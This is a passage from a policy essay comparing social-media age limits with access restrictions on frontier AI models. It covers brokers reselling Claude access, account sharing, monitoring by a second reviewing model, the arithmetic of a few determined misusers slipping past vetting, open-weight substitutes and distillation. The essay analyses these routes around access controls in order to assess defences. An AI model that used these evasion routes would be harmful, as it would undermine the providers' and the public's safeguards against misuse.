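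A strict company may also lose business to a lax one, as strict adult websites did in Britain. Anthropic chose to give up Chinese-owned customers, and some of them have presumably moved to competitors. An industry-wide rule would remove this disadvantage among American companies, but foreign competitors could still take the customers.

Demand matters here too. Chinese programmers can legally use capable domestic models, yet brokers still find buyers for Claude, so some people must not consider the domestic models close enough to it. Most of these buyers seem to risk little more than a closed account. Many people at Chinese-owned firms had got used to Claude before the ownership bar, so they may have reacted as Instagram users in China did when the app was suddenly blocked, though nobody has tested this.

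### What a hosted model changes

The social media findings apply less well to frontier models once someone has signed in. A frontier model normally runs on its maker's servers or a cloud partner's, so one of them controls the computers that handle every request. Anthropic monitors use and can warn, slow down or cut off suspicious accounts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added a second, larger model that reviews higher-risk conversations and can withhold the answer (Fortune (2026)).

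A single Instagram post rarely shows that its author is 15, but the purpose of a request for help breaking into a hospital's network is obvious, whoever sends it. An AI company that has misjudged a customer therefore has another chance to prevent harm each time that customer makes a request.

Monitoring also has limits. Someone testing a bank's defences and someone planning to rob it may ask the same question, which is why OpenAI wants to know who is asking. Anthropic says the Alibaba campaign lasted more than six weeks, and closing the accounts afterwards couldn't take back the answers. OpenAI also agrees not to keep some business customers' data, though it requires them to set up separate safety processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

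Many customers for the strongest models are companies, which makes limits easier to enforce. A company has registration papers, a bank account and a reputation to lose, and there are few enough of these customers for staff to review each one, which Instagram could not do with millions of teenagers. But Ant Financial and ByteDance are companies too, and a subsidiary in another country has its own registration papers. Documents are better evidence that a business exists than of who is using its account.

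### Four features compared

| Feature | Age limits on social media | Limits on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Network effect | Strong, because friends are on the platform | Weak, though competitors' use adds pressure |
| Proof of eligibility | One fact, age, which most people can document | Location, ownership and purpose, which are harder to prove |
| Substitutes | Other apps, often without the same friends | Open-weight models some months behind |
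| Whose compliance matters | Most of the age group | For severe misuse, a few determined people |

The biggest reason not to apply the peer explanation to frontier models is that their network effect is weak. Claude doesn't become less useful to one customer when others lose access, so closing accounts all at once has no special advantage over closing them one by one. People may still feel pressure from competitors, as the two analysts competing for a promotion did. A Chinese software firm has more reason to look for a way to use Claude if its rivals have quietly found one.

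Resale could also create a mild network effect. As more people buy from brokers, more brokers would enter the market, making it easier and cheaper for others to buy. If so, early enforcement against resellers would be worth more than the same effort later. There is no data on this yet.

Eligibility is harder to prove than with age limits, because what matters most is what a person plans to do with the model, and no document shows that. Companies therefore check country, employer and profession, which they hope are related to purpose, but these are rough guides. The ownership bar excludes a harmless restaurant chain with a Chinese parent company and lets through an American who wants to rob a bank. Daybreak asks applicants to describe their work, which gets closer to purpose but relies partly on their honesty.

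One weakness of the Chinese gaming checks was that people could lend their identities, and hardware keys make that harder. Someone who shares a Daybreak account has to hand over a physical object, so a broker can't easily sell the same login to a hundred people. But the key doesn't prove that its holder is the person who passed the identity check.

The purpose of a limit determines whose compliance matters. If Anthropic wants to keep Chinese companies from gaining a commercial advantage, average use across those companies matters, and something like the compliance formula would be a fair test. If it wants to stop rival labs from copying Claude, only a handful of organisations matter. The number is probably smaller still if the aim is to prevent a terrorist attack.

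### Fifty determined people

Suppose that 50 people in the world are determined to misuse a model for something terrible, and that the checks are good enough to give each of them only a 2% chance of getting in. The chance that a particular one fails is 0.98. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

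1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Checks that stop 98% of the people they target would be very successful by the standards of the Australian law, but as limits on frontier models they would fail more often than not.

| Each person's chance of getting in | Chance that at least one of 50 does |
|---|---|
| 2% | 64% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

Halving the individual chance reduces the overall chance by much less than half. The checks would have to be about twenty times better to bring the overall chance down to 5%.

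An average over all restricted people can hide the problem completely. If a limit covers a million people and only these 50 evade it, compliance is 99.995%. If 45 harmless people evaded it instead, compliance would be only slightly higher. A survey like the Australian regulator's couldn't detect the difference, and probably wouldn't include any of the 50.

The example assumes that each person tries once and that attempts are independent, and neither would hold in real life. If each person tries three times with the same chance each time, the probability that at least one gets in rises to 95%. If all 50 try once through the same broker, they succeed or fail together. The chance of a breach is then only 2%, but a breach lets in all 50, so the average number who get in is still one, the same as with independent single attempts. A reseller market makes breaches more like this, with long periods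 without any and then many people getting in at once.

Because the provider controls the servers, it can still stop people who get past the entry check before they do harm. If monitoring stops nine in ten of them before they learn anything useful, each person's chance of success drops from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 64% to about 10%. This calculation is optimistic, because someone skilled enough to beat the entry check is probably better than average at avoiding notice.

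Vetting also makes monitoring easier. A monitor that wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would raise 10,000 false alarms among ten million ordinary users, and staff would struggle to find the few real cases of misuse. Among 20,000 vetted users it would raise 20, and staff could review them all. This is a good argument for reserving the riskiest abilities for a small group, even if a few dishonest people get into it.

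### How long a limit can matter

All of this applies only while the ability is available nowhere else. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its maker can't see how people use it, close their accounts or take it back. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions on a frontier model delay access to a given ability rather than prevent it.

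Suppose a closed model first becomes able to do something dangerous in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in September. Perfect checks would restrict access to that ability for eight months if they began in January, but for only two if they began in July, after a few bad incidents. A company can keep restricting its models' newest abilities, but each one stays restricted only until an open-weight model can match it.

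Leaks can shorten the delay for everyone. If a lab collects millions of answers from Claude, trains its own model on them and releases it for download, people who never had a fraudulent account get some of the benefit. This is the best reason for treating this practice, known as distillation, as more than a commercial dispute. But nobody outside these companies can say how much it speeds up the development of Chinese models, which also improve through their makers' own research.

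Critics thought it was too late for the June restrictions to delay access to dangerous capabilities. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, and found no risks that other public models, including some made in China, didn't already pose (Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026)). If he was right, shutting down Fable inconvenienced its customers without making anyone safer. Stamos works for an AI security company and was judging from one analysis, but a broad group of security experts also objected.

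A limit on a model can also make its substitutes more popular. Lo (2026) argues in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's models points the rest of the world towards China's open alternatives. American companies can't monitor the people who switch. This matters for the few people the restriction was meant to stop, though it may not for someone like a translator in Brazil.

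The planned American review wouldn't cover all open models either. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the framework would leave out cheaper ones. The exemption makes sense if these models are too weak to be dangerous, but a model judged harmless today may do next year what Mythos did in April, and nobody can recall an open model after its release.

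### Controlling access or building defences

Supporters of controlled access argue that a few months can be very valuable. OpenAI describes strong cyber models as "powerful force multipliers for network defenders" and wants defenders to have them while attackers don't. It says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its vetting won't prevent all misuse but, combined with other safeguards, lowers the risk enough for it to share abilities it would otherwise have to withhold. On this view, imperfect vetting is better than giving those abilities to nobody or to everybody.

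Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), also in this camp, take a harder line in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare the problem to keeping uranium and chemical weapons away from terrorists, which governments have done fairly well for decades without stopping every smuggler. The comparison is weaker for software, which people can copy for free, so the paper emphasizes controlling AI chips and guarding the files of the strongest models.

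Those who would rather build society's defences think the delay is too short and extending it would be too burdensome. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that reaching a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so stopping its spread would require increasingly intrusive control. She calls the time between an ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare.

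In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be marketing or a scam, and a spam filter is better able to distinguish them because it has information about the sender. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into such downstream defences. They worry that restricting powerful AI to a few approved organisations concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

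The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Glasswing and Daybreak are restrictions meant to let defenders find and fix flaws first, which is one way of using Toner's buffer. Toner doesn't object to developers releasing models gradually. The camps disagree about how far to go after the first few months and who should bear the burden of the delay.

Cybersecurity and biology may call for different approaches. A software company that learns of a flaw can often publish a fix within days, so even a short head start is useful, although many organisations are slow to install updates. Vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation take years, so eight months is too short to finish them. That can be an argument for stricter and longer limits, or for starting work on these defences long before any model needs restricting.

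Access limits also keep out some defenders. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so a volunteer who maintains software used by many banks may have to work without it while criminals wait for an open-weight equivalent. Fable's shutdown took a tool away from people who were finding flaws as well as from anyone who wanted to exploit them. Limits will exclude defenders more often if they depend more on users' nationality than on their purpose.

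Anthropic and OpenAI could help settle the argument by publishing how many serious flaws their vetted partners found during their head start, how many they fixed, and how many were still open when an open-weight model could find them too. If partners had fixed most of them by then, the restrictions would have provided real protection despite the fraudulent accounts. If most were still open, a longer delay would be of little use unless fixes could also be installed faster.
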